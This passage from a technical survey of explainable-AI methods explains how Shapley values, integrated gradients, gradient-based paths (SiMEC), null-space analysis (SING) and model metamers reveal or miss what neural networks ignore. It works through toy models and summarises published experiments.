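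Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how conditional and marginal replacement differ using the model f = x1 and two binary features that are always equal. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur half the time. At (1, 1), conditional replacement gives x2 a score of ¼, although the model never uses it. If x2 joins first, it reveals x1 and raises the expected output from ½ to 1. If x2 joins second, the output doesn't change, so the average increase is ¼. Marginal replacement gives x2 a score of 0.

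A second model, g = x1 + 4·x1·(1 − x2), agrees with f on both observed pairs, but g(1, 0) is 5 while f(1, 0) is 1. Conditional replacement never evaluates the model at (1, 0), so it gives x2 a score of ¼ in both models. Marginal replacement does evaluate it there and gives x2 a score of −1 in g. Marginal replacement can therefore distinguish two models that testing on the observed data cannot.

However, marginal replacement only recombines values that occur in the data. In the three-model example, x2 is always 0, so replacing it changes nothing and its score is 0 even for Model B. The formula for linear models in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the same result. Feature i's score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ is its mean, so the score for x2 in Model B is 5 × (0 − 0) = 0.

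| Method, applied at (0.5, 0) | Inputs it tries | Score of x2 in A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The input and its immediate surroundings | 0, 5, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | A line within the data | 0, 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 4) | A line that leaves the data | 0, −20, −2 |
| LIME, standard deviation 0.32 | Random points close by | 0, 5, 0 |
| LIME, standard deviation 2 | Random points further away | 0, 5, 0.16 |
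| Shapley values, marginal or conditional | Observed values of each feature | 0, 0, 0 |

Many attributions have a common form that shows which inputs they depend on. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that are linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores, and whose scores change little when the model's outputs change little everywhere. For continuous models on a bounded input space, each such score is a weighted sum (strictly, an integral) of the model's outputs:

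φᵢ(x, f) = ∫ f(y) dμᵢ,ₓ(y).

The weights μ may be negative. If a method gives no weight to some region, changes to the model there cannot affect the score. The result doesn't cover plain gradients, because a tiny ripple in the outputs can have steep slopes.

An attribution method can spread its weights over the whole input space and still not show a hidden dependence on a feature in that feature's own score. In one of Taimeskhanov and Garreau's constructions, a feature's score is the model's output averaged over all values of the other features. If x1 ranges from 0 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 4, x1 scores 0.5 in Model A, 10.5 in Model B and 1 in Model C. x2 scores 0.5 in all three, so the models' different responses to x2 appear only in the score of x1.

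### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued for years about whether to use marginal or conditional replacement. Marginal replacement runs the model on what critics call "impossible data points". Combining one patient's age with another's pregnancy status, for instance, may produce a pregnant eighty-year-old. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites the argument that marginal values can give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. Critics of conditional replacement object that it credits features the model doesn't use.

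Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement by distinguishing a real person's features from the numbers entered into a program. Age and pregnancy constrain each other in patients, but anyone can enter any pair of values. Marginal replacement sets one entry by hand and leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, which shows how that entry affects the program's output but supports no causal claim about the patients themselves.

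Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose, because marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data". They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell far more when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model to predict it. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

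*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. But conditional values are unsuitable for finding invariances, because they can be nonzero for a feature the model ignores and are identical for models that differ only outside the observed data.

Freiesleben and König object to the off-data inputs themselves. Models trained on the same data with similar test accuracy give different outputs for such inputs, so an explanation that relies on them partly reflects how one particular model extrapolates. In an example from Baehrens and colleagues, the output of a common type of support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) is positive near one class, negative near the other and close to zero far from both. On the far side of the negative class, moving further away raises the output towards zero. The gradient there describes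 the function correctly, but someone who takes it to describe the classes will wrongly conclude that the input is becoming more like the positive class.

The objection is weaker for invariances, because they are properties of the function itself. Models give different outputs outside the data, so someone who wants to know which model they have must look there. Freiesleben and König accept that the model is defined there.

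Part of the objection still holds, because one score can mix realistic and impossible inputs. The score of −1 for x2 in the model g comes entirely from the input (1, 0), but a user can't tell that from the score alone. If (1, 0) cannot occur naturally, a hospital worried about its new scanner can ignore it, but someone expecting an attacker has to consider it. A list of the inputs that changed the output would be more useful to both than an averaged score.

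A user who can obtain natural inputs of a new kind could instead compute attributions on them. Li, Qiao and colleagues tried this in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (2023), using photographs from wildlife cameras at locations absent from training. For a normally trained model, a fidelity score for the explanations fell from 0.778 to 0.584, and the explanations highlighted background such as tree branches. The model may have been using the branches, so the highlighting doesn't by itself show that the explanations were wrong, but the lower fidelity suggests that attributions become less reliable on such inputs.

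### What a score of zero means

If the gradient for a feature is zero, a very small change to that feature leaves the output essentially unchanged at that input. As Model C shows, we cannot infer from this local insensitivity how larger changes would affect the output.

A score of zero from integrated gradients or Shapley values doesn't guarantee that the model is insensitive to a feature, even near the input being explained. For example, Model D returns x1 + 5·x2 − 10·ReLU(x2 − 2) and also agrees with the other models on the data. Its output rises with x2 at a slope of 5 until x2 is 2, then falls at the same rate and is back at x1 when x2 is 4. With a baseline of (0, 4), the rise and fall cancel out and x2 scores 0, although the output is highly sensitive to x2 at the input being explained.

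Shapley values can cancel in the same way. With two binary features that are always equal in the data, the model h = x1 + 4·(x1 − x2)² gives x2 a marginal Shapley value of 0 at (1, 1), yet changing x2 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 5. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers mistakenly inferred from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival outcome.

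Nonzero scores support a firmer conclusion, because integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values always give 0 to any feature the function never depends on. Apart from numerical error, a nonzero score proves that the output depends on the feature somewhere. The score of −2 shows that Model C is not invariant to x2, even though x2 never varies in the data. Attributions can thus rule out an invariance beyond the data, but they don't show where it fails. An analyst can't tell from the −2 that the dependence begins at x2 = 2.

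### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that cases like Model D are not rare exceptions among the functions a neural network can represent. Their theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete, in their sense, if its scores add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over a baseline distribution, which may be a single point or the training data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

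The theorems rest on two assumptions:

- The baseline distribution gives some weight to values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. An all-black image or a varied training set nearly always does.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this when the local behaviour is itself piecewise linear.

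For any behaviour near x as one feature varies, and any number, some model in the class has exactly that behaviour, and every complete and linear method gives the feature that number as its score for that model.

Models that depend on only one feature show why. For these models, completeness and linearity force the feature's score to equal the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the function away from x can therefore give the score any value while leaving the function near x unchanged. Model D is steep near the data but has a score of 0. Conversely, x1 + k·ReLU(x2 − 2) is flat in x2 near the data for every k, but x2's score from the baseline (0, 4) is −2k, which can be any number.

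Therefore, a user cannot reliably determine from the score alone whether the model responds to a feature near x. For any rule based on the score, the detection rate guaranteed across all models in the class is never higher than the worst false-alarm rate, so the rule does no better than a coin toss.

Freiesleben and König recommend using several kinds of explanation, because it may be possible to fool some methods but not all at once. Using several methods doesn't help if they are all complete and linear and share a baseline, since a single model can then fool them all. Varying the baseline helps, because each new baseline brings in the model's outputs at other inputs.

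The theorems still allow some inferences. The usual attributions are reliable for linear models. In a sufficiently small neighbourhood, the plain gradient is perfectly reliable, while methods that are both complete and linear can still fail because they depend on the model's outputs far away. The theorems also guarantee failure only for worst-case models, which training might seldom produce.

Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, ten networks per dataset. They moved single features by up to 10 per cent of their range and compared the resulting change in output with the attribution scores. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. Each feature in the image tests was a single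 pixel, so those results may not apply to larger regions.

Their remedy is to query the model directly. Suppose the output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. If changing a feature by up to δ moves the output by ε somewhere, nearby values must move it too, so random queries have a fair chance of detecting the effect. With n queries, the detection rate is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

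and there are no false alarms. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a detection rate of 92 per cent. For ten features at once, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a rate above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. The user must also know L, and the guarantee ends at the distance δ.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that for smooth models, any method satisfying three common axioms and a continuity condition equals the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus an error that depends on the model's curvature. They consider this too restrictive and keep only the linearity axiom. Without completeness, the impossibility theorem no longer applies, but a weighted sum of outputs can still cancel to zero when the model reacts strongly to the feature.

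*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, complete and stable under retraining at once. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features from a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must differ between them. If a ranking stays the same after retraining, the model may therefore still have changed which features it ignores.

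### Concepts whose absence matters

Standard attribution can make a model look indifferent to something it responds to strongly and consistently. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons that *encode the absence* of a concept, meaning that adding the concept to the input lowers their activation. Such a neuron can arise when a network combines a positive signal from one concept with a negative weight on another.

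A small network was trained to distinguish images with a green pixel from images without one. Its output for "no green pixel" rose when red or blue pixels were present and fell when a green one was. Integrated gradients, applied to images without a green pixel, highlighted only the red and blue pixels. A reader could conclude that green is irrelevant to that output, although adding a green pixel would sharply reduce it. The formula alone can produce this error, because it multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel scores zero however strongly the output would react to colour there.

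The effect also occurs in networks trained on ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each channel in a late layer and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, the mean activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one, but only 0.94 with one of the patches that activated the channel least. ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern, while the drop in a vision transformer was modest.

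They fix this by computing the score for a class on images of *other* classes, where the missing concept may be present and receive a negative score. On images with a green pixel, this revealed the suppressing effect. They also search for what activates a neuron least, as well as what activates it most.

The standard approach can overlook a network's reliance on the absence of a feature, as an experiment with skin images shows. In the training data, every benign image contained a colourful patch and no malignant image did. An established remedy penalises any attribution to the patch when the network predicts "benign". The resulting network classified 88 per cent of malignant images correctly, but only 17 per cent once they contained a patch, because it still treated the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Also penalising the patch's effect on the "malignant" output raised accuracy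 on malignant images with a patch to 43 per cent. Hesse and colleagues consider the bias largely removed, since accuracy on unbiased data matched that of a network trained without the bias. But accuracy on malignant images without a patch was still 88 per cent, so the network was far from invariant to the patch.

Using images from other classes gives the attribution a wider set of inputs, but they still come from the available data. If a concept suppresses a neuron but appears in none of the images, the repaired attribution will miss it too.

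## Following the directions a model ignores

An attribution method can miss model C's dependence on x2 because its user chooses in advance which inputs to test. Benfenati and colleagues instead use the model's derivatives to choose inputs. From a starting input, they compute which tiny changes leave the output unchanged, make one of them, and repeat the calculation at the new point. The resulting path stays within the starting input's equivalence class, and it can leave the observed region because it needs no data beyond the starting point.

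### The pullback metric

Suppose a model f takes n numbers and returns m. Its Jacobian J at an input x is a matrix with m rows and n columns, in which each row lists the slopes of one output with respect to every input feature. For a model with a single output, J is just the gradient written as a row. A very small step v changes the output by about Jv, and the squared size of that change is

‖Jv‖² = vᵀJᵀJv = vᵀgv, where g = JᵀJ.

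The n-by-n matrix g is the *pullback metric*. It defines the length of a step in the input space as the ordinary distance the output moves.

A *null direction* at x is a direction v in which a very small step does not change the output, so Jv = 0. The null directions are exactly the eigenvectors of g with eigenvalue zero. If Jv = 0, then gv = Jᵀ(Jv) = 0. Conversely, if gv = 0, then ‖Jv‖² = vᵀgv = 0, so Jv = 0. Along any other unit eigenvector, the output changes at rate √λ, where λ is the eigenvalue.

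*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (Benfenati and Marta, 2021) gives an example with three inputs and two outputs, x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 and 3·x1 + x2 + 5·x3. The null direction is (8, 1, −5), because 8 + 2 − 10 = 0 and 24 + 1 − 25 = 0. This model is linear, so the null direction is the same everywhere and each equivalence class is a straight line. In a nonlinear model, the null direction usually changes from point to point. For example, the null direction of f = ½·x1² + x2 is (1, −x1), and the equivalence classes are parabolas.

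### Tracing model C from a data point

Model C returns x1 + ReLU(x2 − 2). At the data point (0.5, 0), J is (1, 0), so the null direction is (0, 1). A path upwards from there keeps both x1 and the output at 0.5 until x2 reaches 2. Beyond that, J is (1, 1) and the null direction becomes (−1, 1). To keep the output at 0.5, the path turns and follows the line x1 + x2 = 2.5, through (0, 2.5) and (−0.5, 3).

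In model A, the path would continue straight up. A path that starts at a data point therefore distinguishes the two models, which their outputs and gradients at that point can't do. It also shows where C's dependence on x2 begins.

The analyst no longer has to guess a baseline, but the path must still go far enough in the right direction. For example, a path that starts downward from (0.5, 0) never reaches C's threshold.

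### The SiMEC algorithm

Benfenati and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called SiMEC, short for Singular Metric Equivalence Class ("singular" means that g has zero eigenvalues). They apply it to Transformers, which first convert the patches of an image or the tokens of a text (words and pieces of words) into vectors called embeddings. Words can't change by tiny amounts but embeddings can, so the search takes place among embeddings. It goes as follows:

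1. Compute J at the current point x and form g = JᵀJ.
2. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of g.
3. Pick at random one eigenvector v whose eigenvalue is zero.
4. Move to x + δv, where δ = η·√(λmin/λmax). Here λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest nonzero eigenvalues in absolute value, and η is a multiplier that the user sets.
5. Repeat K times, and project the results into a feasible region.

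For example, if the nonzero eigenvalues range from 0.01 to 4, the step length is 0.05 with η = 1 and 0.5 with η = 10. A companion algorithm, SiMExp, differs only by picking an eigenvector with a *nonzero* eigenvalue, so the output changes and the path crosses from one equivalence class to another.

The feasible region is a box whose sides Benfenati and colleagues calculate from the embedding layer's weights and the permitted range of input values. They acknowledge that the box extends somewhat beyond the embeddings that real inputs produce. To make a result readable, they convert it back into an image or text. They built their image models so that the embedding step is invertible, and for text they use the layers that a language model uses to predict missing words.

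Finding the eigenvectors takes the most computation, and the amount grows with the cube of n, so doubling n multiplies it by eight. On an H100 graphics processor, one step took on average 0.05 seconds per image patch for MNIST and about 0.3 seconds per token for text. Benfenati and colleagues suggest partial decompositions for larger models. When a classifier has few outputs, a faster way to get a null direction is to subtract from any vector v the part that affects the output, leaving v − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jv. If the rows of J are independent, this requires inverting only an m-by-m matrix.

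### Experiments on images and text

Benfenati and colleagues tested both algorithms on four Transformers. Two classified images, from MNIST and from CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The other two were versions of BERT, an early language model. One labelled comments as neutral, offensive or hate speech, and the other filled in missing words in WinoBias, a set of sentences for studying gender bias. Each run had 1,000 steps. The algorithms could change every patch of an image, but only the token with the highest attribution score in a text.

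SiMEC kept the probability of the original class constant, at an average of 0.878 on CIFAR10 and 0.884 on the comments. SiMExp lowered it to 0.705 and 0.439. A simpler search, which used the gradient and random noise with the same average step length, was worse both at staying in a class and at leaving it. The next table shows how many times the class ranking changed, on average, per 1,000 steps.

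| Algorithm and multiplier | MNIST | CIFAR10 | WinoBias | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiMEC, η = 1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SiMEC, η = 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| SiMExp, η = 1 | 1.31 | 2.60 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| SiMExp, η = 10 | 11.91 | 18.70 | 3.25 | 3.64 |

SiMEC changed the class ranking in only a few cases and never changed the top class. The method therefore works as the theory predicts on real Transformers, even with steps ten times the default length.

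The experiments provide much less evidence about what these models ignore. SiMEC's decoded images and texts changed by only about 0.002 per step on average, compared with 0.083 for SiMExp, and SiMExp's paths covered roughly ten times the volume. When Benfenati and colleagues ran the decoded SiMEC inputs through the models again, the predictions matched those for the embeddings almost perfectly, with a median distance of 0.0 between the two sets of probabilities. However, a good match is easier to get when the decoded input has hardly changed. In one CIFAR10 example, the images from both algorithms still looked like the original cat after 750 steps, although the model classified SiMExp's image as a dog. None of these results measures how far the paths went from the training data.

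### Where a path goes wrong or cannot go

Each SiMEC step is a straight line, but the equivalence class is usually curved. For f = ½·x1² + x2, a step that moves x1 by δ along the null direction raises the output by δ²/2. Moving x1 by 1 takes 1/δ steps, so the total error is δ/2, or 0.05 for δ = 0.1. Halving δ halves the error but doubles the number of steps. An analyst can measure the error by comparing the model's outputs at the start and end of the path.

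ReLU networks, by contrast, are linear within each of many regions, so a path makes no error inside a region but can make one when it crosses a border. In model C, a path that starts at (0.5, 0) and takes steps of 0.3 reaches x2 = 1.8 after six steps. The seventh step takes it to x2 = 2.1, where the output is 0.6 instead of 0.5. Every later step keeps the output at 0.6, so the path follows a neighbouring class. SiMEC's default step could overshoot by more. Its length is 1 in this model because C has only one nonzero eigenvalue at each point.

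The original theory assumed smooth networks. *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (Benfenati and Marta, 2024) extends it to ReLU networks, but not to max pooling, a common operation that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. With ReLUs, the equivalence classes of a single model can have different dimensions. For example, if a model with three inputs returns ReLU(3·x1), the inputs with any given positive output form a plane, but the inputs with output 0 fill half of the space.

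Rounding can also make an influential direction look null. Benfenati and Marta point out that computers treat sufficiently small eigenvalues as zero. Suppose a classifier returns a probability p, and its logit rises with a slope of 1 in some direction. At p = 0.9999, the slope of the probability is p(1 − p), about 10⁻⁴, and the eigenvalue is its square, about 10⁻⁸. Single-precision software that ignores eigenvalues below 10⁻⁷ would count this direction as null. The problem is worst where a model is most confident, and computing g from the logits avoids it.

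The choice of feasible region also matters. Benfenati and Marta want to keep paths within the range of valid data, partly because a network "does not approximate any meaningful function" outside it. They compare stopping at the boundary with projecting back inside, and show that projection can approximate the class poorly. If valid inputs to model C have x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 4, the path hits the boundary at (0, 2.5). Its next step might lead to (−0.1, 2.6), which projection moves to (0, 2.6), where the output is 0.6. If the analyst had taken the region from the observed values, x2 would have to stay at 0 and the path could not start. For images, limiting each pixel to valid values excludes a brightness of 257 but still allows every pattern of static.

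Finally, a path can reach only the connected piece of the equivalence class in which it starts. Model D from the previous section, x1 + 5·x2 − 10·ReLU(x2 − 2), returns 0.5 at both (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 4). The path between these points must pass through (−9.5, 2). If x1 must lie between 0 and 1, the class splits into two pieces, one with x2 between 0 and 0.1 and the other with x2 between 3.9 and 4. A path from the data point then cannot reach the second piece, however small its steps. Restricting a search to realistic inputs can therefore make it miss other realistic inputs that give the same output.

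### At least 774 null directions

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a digit classifier has 10 logits. The classifier's Jacobian has 10 rows, so at most 10 independent directions can affect the logits, and at least 774 null directions remain at every input. If the classifier outputs probabilities instead, there are at least 775, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

This count follows from the shape of J alone. An untrained network with random weights also has at least 774 null directions, so finding one is not evidence of what a network has learned. Most null directions look like static. A random pattern of pixel changes has on average 774/784, or 98.7 per cent, of its squared length in the null directions, so a randomly chosen null direction differs only slightly from plain noise.

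Nobody can explore so many directions exhaustively, either. Benfenati and Marta calculate that a grid covering the class would have 2^7740 points (more than 10^2329) after ten steps. They therefore take a random walk, and estimate that the chance of visiting the same image twice is about 0.06 per cent. But a walk that rarely repeats itself can still miss nearly all of the class. After 1,000 steps in random directions, it ends only about 32 step lengths (the square root of 1,000) from its start, and has typically moved about one step length along any one of the 774 directions. If a model had a threshold like C's twenty steps away in one direction, the random walk would almost certainly miss it, whereas a path aimed in that direction would find it.

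An analyst must therefore choose which directions to follow, which requires knowing what they mean. An analyst who has a specific change in mind, such as brightening the background, can write it as a vector v and compute ‖Jv‖. This tests whether the model ignores that change at one point, but it doesn't reveal ignored changes that nobody has thought of.

### Translating null directions into words

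Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, start from the null directions and look for their meaning. Their method, SING, examines the last layer of an image classifier instead of its pixels. This layer usually takes a vector of features a, which the earlier layers have computed, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights W to get the logits (adding constants, which don't matter here). If Wu = 0, then

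W(a + u) = Wa + Wu = Wa.

Because the layer is linear, this holds exactly for every a and for steps of any length. The vectors u with Wu = 0 form the *null space* of W, and a singular value decomposition finds them from the weights without any data. If the features of any two images in an ordinary network differ only by such a vector, the classifier must give both images the same logits, even if neither resembles the training data.

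It covers only some of the model's invariances, because the earlier layers also discard information when computing a. There may also be no image with the features a + u. But null-space changes do occur on real inputs. Yadid and colleagues cite work by Idnani and colleagues, who traced misclassifications of unfamiliar inputs to features that had drifted into the null space.

SING describes the null space in words using CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors, so that an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. Yadid and colleagues fit a linear map T, the *translator*, which predicts CLIP's vector for an image from the classifier's feature vector a. They then remove the null-space part of a, which gives a new vector a′ with the same logits. The *Image Score* is the angle between T(a) and T(a′). The *Attribute Score* is the angle between T(a) and a caption such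 as "an image of a jellyfish", minus the angle between T(a′) and that caption. A good classifier should have a high Image Score, because it ignores a lot, and an Attribute Score near zero for the correct class, because it doesn't ignore what identifies that class. In Yadid and colleagues' illustrated example, Image Scores below about 10° and Attribute Scores below about 3° correspond to barely visible changes.

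Yadid and colleagues compared five classifiers trained on ImageNet. DinoViT, a vision Transformer pretrained without labels, had the best ratio of Image Score to Attribute Score, and ResNext101 had the worst. For single classes, DinoViT's Attribute Scores were typically below 1° in size, while ResNet50's were larger and uneven, with porcupines and sports cars among the worst. The two models ranked the classes differently, so the dataset alone probably doesn't explain the differences between classes. Yadid and colleagues conclude that ResNet50 loses class-relevant information in its null space.

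Yadid and colleagues also started from sports cars and moved their features along the null-space direction that brought the translation closest to "jellyfish", up to an Image Score of 40°. The Attribute Score towards "jellyfish" reached about 12° for EfficientNet and ResNet50, 11° for ResNext101 and 9° for BiT-ResNet, but only 5° for DinoViT, while the logits stayed the same by construction. Pictures generated from some of ResNet50's translated features showed marked shifts towards the target. They use these pictures only as illustrations. A classifier given such a picture might well return different logits, because the features it extracts may not match those given to the generator.

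DinoViT's low score may partly reflect the shape of its last layer. ResNet50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions. The code in the supplement to *Make it SING* (2026) gives DinoViT 1,024 features by default, so its null space may have as few as 24. With so few dimensions to move in, steering features towards a jellyfish would be harder whatever the model had learned.

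### Whether the translation can be trusted

The null space comes from the model's weights, but its description in words comes from the translator, which Yadid and colleagues fitted to ImageNet images. Suppose the logits use only feature a1, a2 equals a1 in all of those images, and CLIP's measure of "dog" also equals a1. The translator can then predict "dog" perfectly with any weights on a1 and a2 that add up to 1. Removing a2 would leave the translator's "dog" score unchanged if the weights were 1 and 0, but would reduce it to zero if they were 0 and 1. The penalty on large weights that Yadid and colleagues use favours about ½ and ½, so the translator would place half of the "dog" meaning in the null space. That number would come from the penalty, because a1 and a2 don't differ in any of the images.

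Real features are seldom exactly equal, so the images constrain the translator somewhat. But the translator has the same weakness as concept vectors and sparse autoencoders. If a null direction never varies in the fitting data, the penalty gives it zero weight, and SING reports no change of meaning however different the images along it might look. Removing the null part of a feature vector is also likely to produce a combination of features that was absent from the fitting data.

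Yadid and colleagues checked the translator on 2,000 validation images. Its output had a mean cosine similarity of 0.89 with CLIP's actual vector, and nonlinear translators did only slightly better. A cosine of 0.89 corresponds to an angle of about 27°, more than twice the largest Attribute Score in the jellyfish experiment. Errors common to T(a) and T(a′) may partly cancel when SING compares the two, but nobody knows how much of the error is common. The researchers also trained classifiers on features before and after translation, and the accuracies had a correlation of 0.972 across models. But they used only the *principal* features, the part that affects the logits, while SING's claims concern the part that doesn't. When they replaced CLIP with another vision-language model, EVA02, they got the same ranking of the five classifiers. This makes the ranking less likely to be a peculiarity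 of CLIP, but the new translator still depended on ordinary images.

The captions add a further source of error. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) shows that the vectors of related concepts overlap in models like CLIP, so the score for one concept partly reflects the others. A shift towards "jellyfish" could be mostly a shift towards blue water. Some directions may also have no good description. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that when a method used text prompts to picture a vision model's internal features, the pictures often differed in meaning from the images that activated those features most. The paper attributes this to features that words capture poorly.

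Studying CLIP itself avoids the need for the translator. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies singular value decomposition to the weights of CLIP's attention heads, without any data, and finds heads that specialise in colours, materials or locations. But it interprets only the directions with the largest singular values, which have the strongest effect, and not the ones the heads ignore.

A more direct test of SING would be to find an image whose features actually are a′ and give it to CLIP. The resulting vector would show whether the translator was accurate, and the search would show whether such an image exists.

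## Synthesising inputs that a model treats as the same

A direct test of SING would require a search for an image with given internal features. The search can start from any image and change it until its features match those of a reference, instead of following a path from a known input. The result is a *metamer*, a synthesised input whose internal representation in a model matches that of a reference input. The word comes from research on human perception, where it describes stimuli that differ physically but seem identical, such as two mixtures of light that people see as the same yellow. As *MAME* (2026) notes, metamers also reveal something about what a system responds to, because inputs with the same output must share whatever the system is sensitive to.

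Because the search can start anywhere, it can reach parts of an equivalence class that a SiMEC path cannot. For example, in Model D, x1 + 5·x2 − 10·ReLU(x2 − 2), the class with output 0.5 has an upper piece that no path from the data could reach when x1 had to stay between 0 and 1. A search that starts at (0, 4), where the output is 0, follows the gradient (1, −5) and reaches that piece at about (0.02, 3.90).

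### Metamers that people cannot recognise

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran the study on which most later work builds. They took a natural image x, chose a stage of a network, and recorded the activations h(x) there. Starting from white noise, they then adjusted an image x′ by gradient descent to minimise

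‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖,

while the network's weights stayed fixed. In a feedforward network, each stage depends only on the one before it, so two images that match at one stage also match at all later stages.

The match is never perfect, so Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if its activations were far more similar to the reference's, on three different measures, than the activations of two random training images are to each other. The network also had to give the metamer and the reference the same label.

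They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. They did not require a metamer to look identical to its reference, because a network trained only to name objects may reasonably ignore details that people can see. But if the network ignores only details that are irrelevant to naming the object, people should still be able to name the object in the metamer.

People usually couldn't recognise the metamers. For ten image classifiers, five of them trained on larger datasets than ImageNet, human recognition fell from stage to stage and was near chance at the last stages, although the networks classified the metamers as accurately as the originals. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's answers to them had no reliable pattern. The result was the same for two speech networks, where listeners had to pick a word from 793 options, and for networks trained without labels.

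A poor search could also produce unrecognisable images, but the correlations between the matched activations were generally close to 1, and the remaining variation did not predict which metamers people recognised. These networks therefore treat some inputs far outside any natural dataset as equivalent to natural ones. But looking at a noise-like metamer shows only that the network ignores the difference between that noise and, say, a dog. It doesn't suggest a rule for predicting what else the network ignores.

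Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, made metamers easier for people to recognise than any other change that Feather and colleagues tried. But every model's late-stage metamers remained much harder to recognise than natural images. Other networks tended to fail on the same metamers as people did. If all networks shared their invariances, they would recognise each other's metamers, so Feather and colleagues concluded that each network has its own invariances that the task does not require.

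*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* repeated part of this work, testing whether twelve other networks could recognise the metamers. The adversarially trained networks among the twelve recognised only 12 per cent of late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50, where chance was 8 per cent, but 99 per cent of those from an adversarially trained ResNet50. The search was supposed to match metamers to their references in that layer, but the standard network's metamers were on average 357 units from their references, almost as far apart as two natural images of the same class (385 units). For the adversarially trained network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. By this measure, the search had largely failed for the standard network, which may explain some of the low recognition.

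### Several networks at once, and graphs

If each network has invariances of its own, matching several networks at once should remove them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) by optimising one image for three or four networks, switching to the next network every ten steps. Sets of convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patches, produced recognisable metamers even at 80 per cent of the networks' depth. At that depth, the judging networks recognised 42 per cent of the metamers on average, compared with less than 20 per cent in most earlier experiments.

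Metamers from standard Transformers looked unnatural and were hard to recognise. Those from adversarially trained Transformers looked natural, but other networks often misclassified them, so a metamer that looks natural may not show the same thing as the original image.

An ensemble metamer lies in the intersection of several networks' equivalence classes, which is smaller than any one of them. Together, the networks may constrain details of the image that each alone leaves free, so ensemble metamers should be easier to recognise than those of a single network. They are useful for studying what networks have in common, but an auditor usually has one particular model to examine, and the ensemble removes the invariances peculiar to that model.

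Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, applied the method to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, from the features of each node and its neighbours. They kept the links and synthesised new node features whose first-layer activations matched those of the originals. For a standard graph network on the Cora dataset, the new features had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the originals, yet 96 per cent of the nodes kept their predicted labels. Wider hidden layers reduced the effect. This agrees with the count of null directions, since a layer with more outputs can have fewer input directions that do not affect it.

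Xu and colleagues describe the networks as excessively invariant, but they compare only how similar the features are with how many labels stay the same. They do not establish that the correct labels would change, and they did not ask people to judge the new features. The experiment therefore shows a large invariance, but not whether it is harmful.

### Stretch-and-Squeeze

An ordinary metamer search stops when the activations match, however near the reference it happens to be. Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method that *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* introduced, also pushes the image away. For a reference x*, it looks for images x that

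- *stretch*: maximise ‖h(x) − h(x*)‖, the distance from the reference in the pixels or in a chosen layer;
- *squeeze*: minimise |u(x) − u(x*)|, the change in the activation u of a single unit further on.

The search is evolutionary and needs no gradients:

1. Draw 50 codes of 4,096 numbers each, and let a pretrained generator turn each code into an image.
2. Run the images through the network and record both quantities.
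3. Rank the images. One image beats another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Among images that don't beat each other, those whose activation is closer to the reference's come first.
4. Use the best 30 per cent to update the distribution from which the next 50 codes come.

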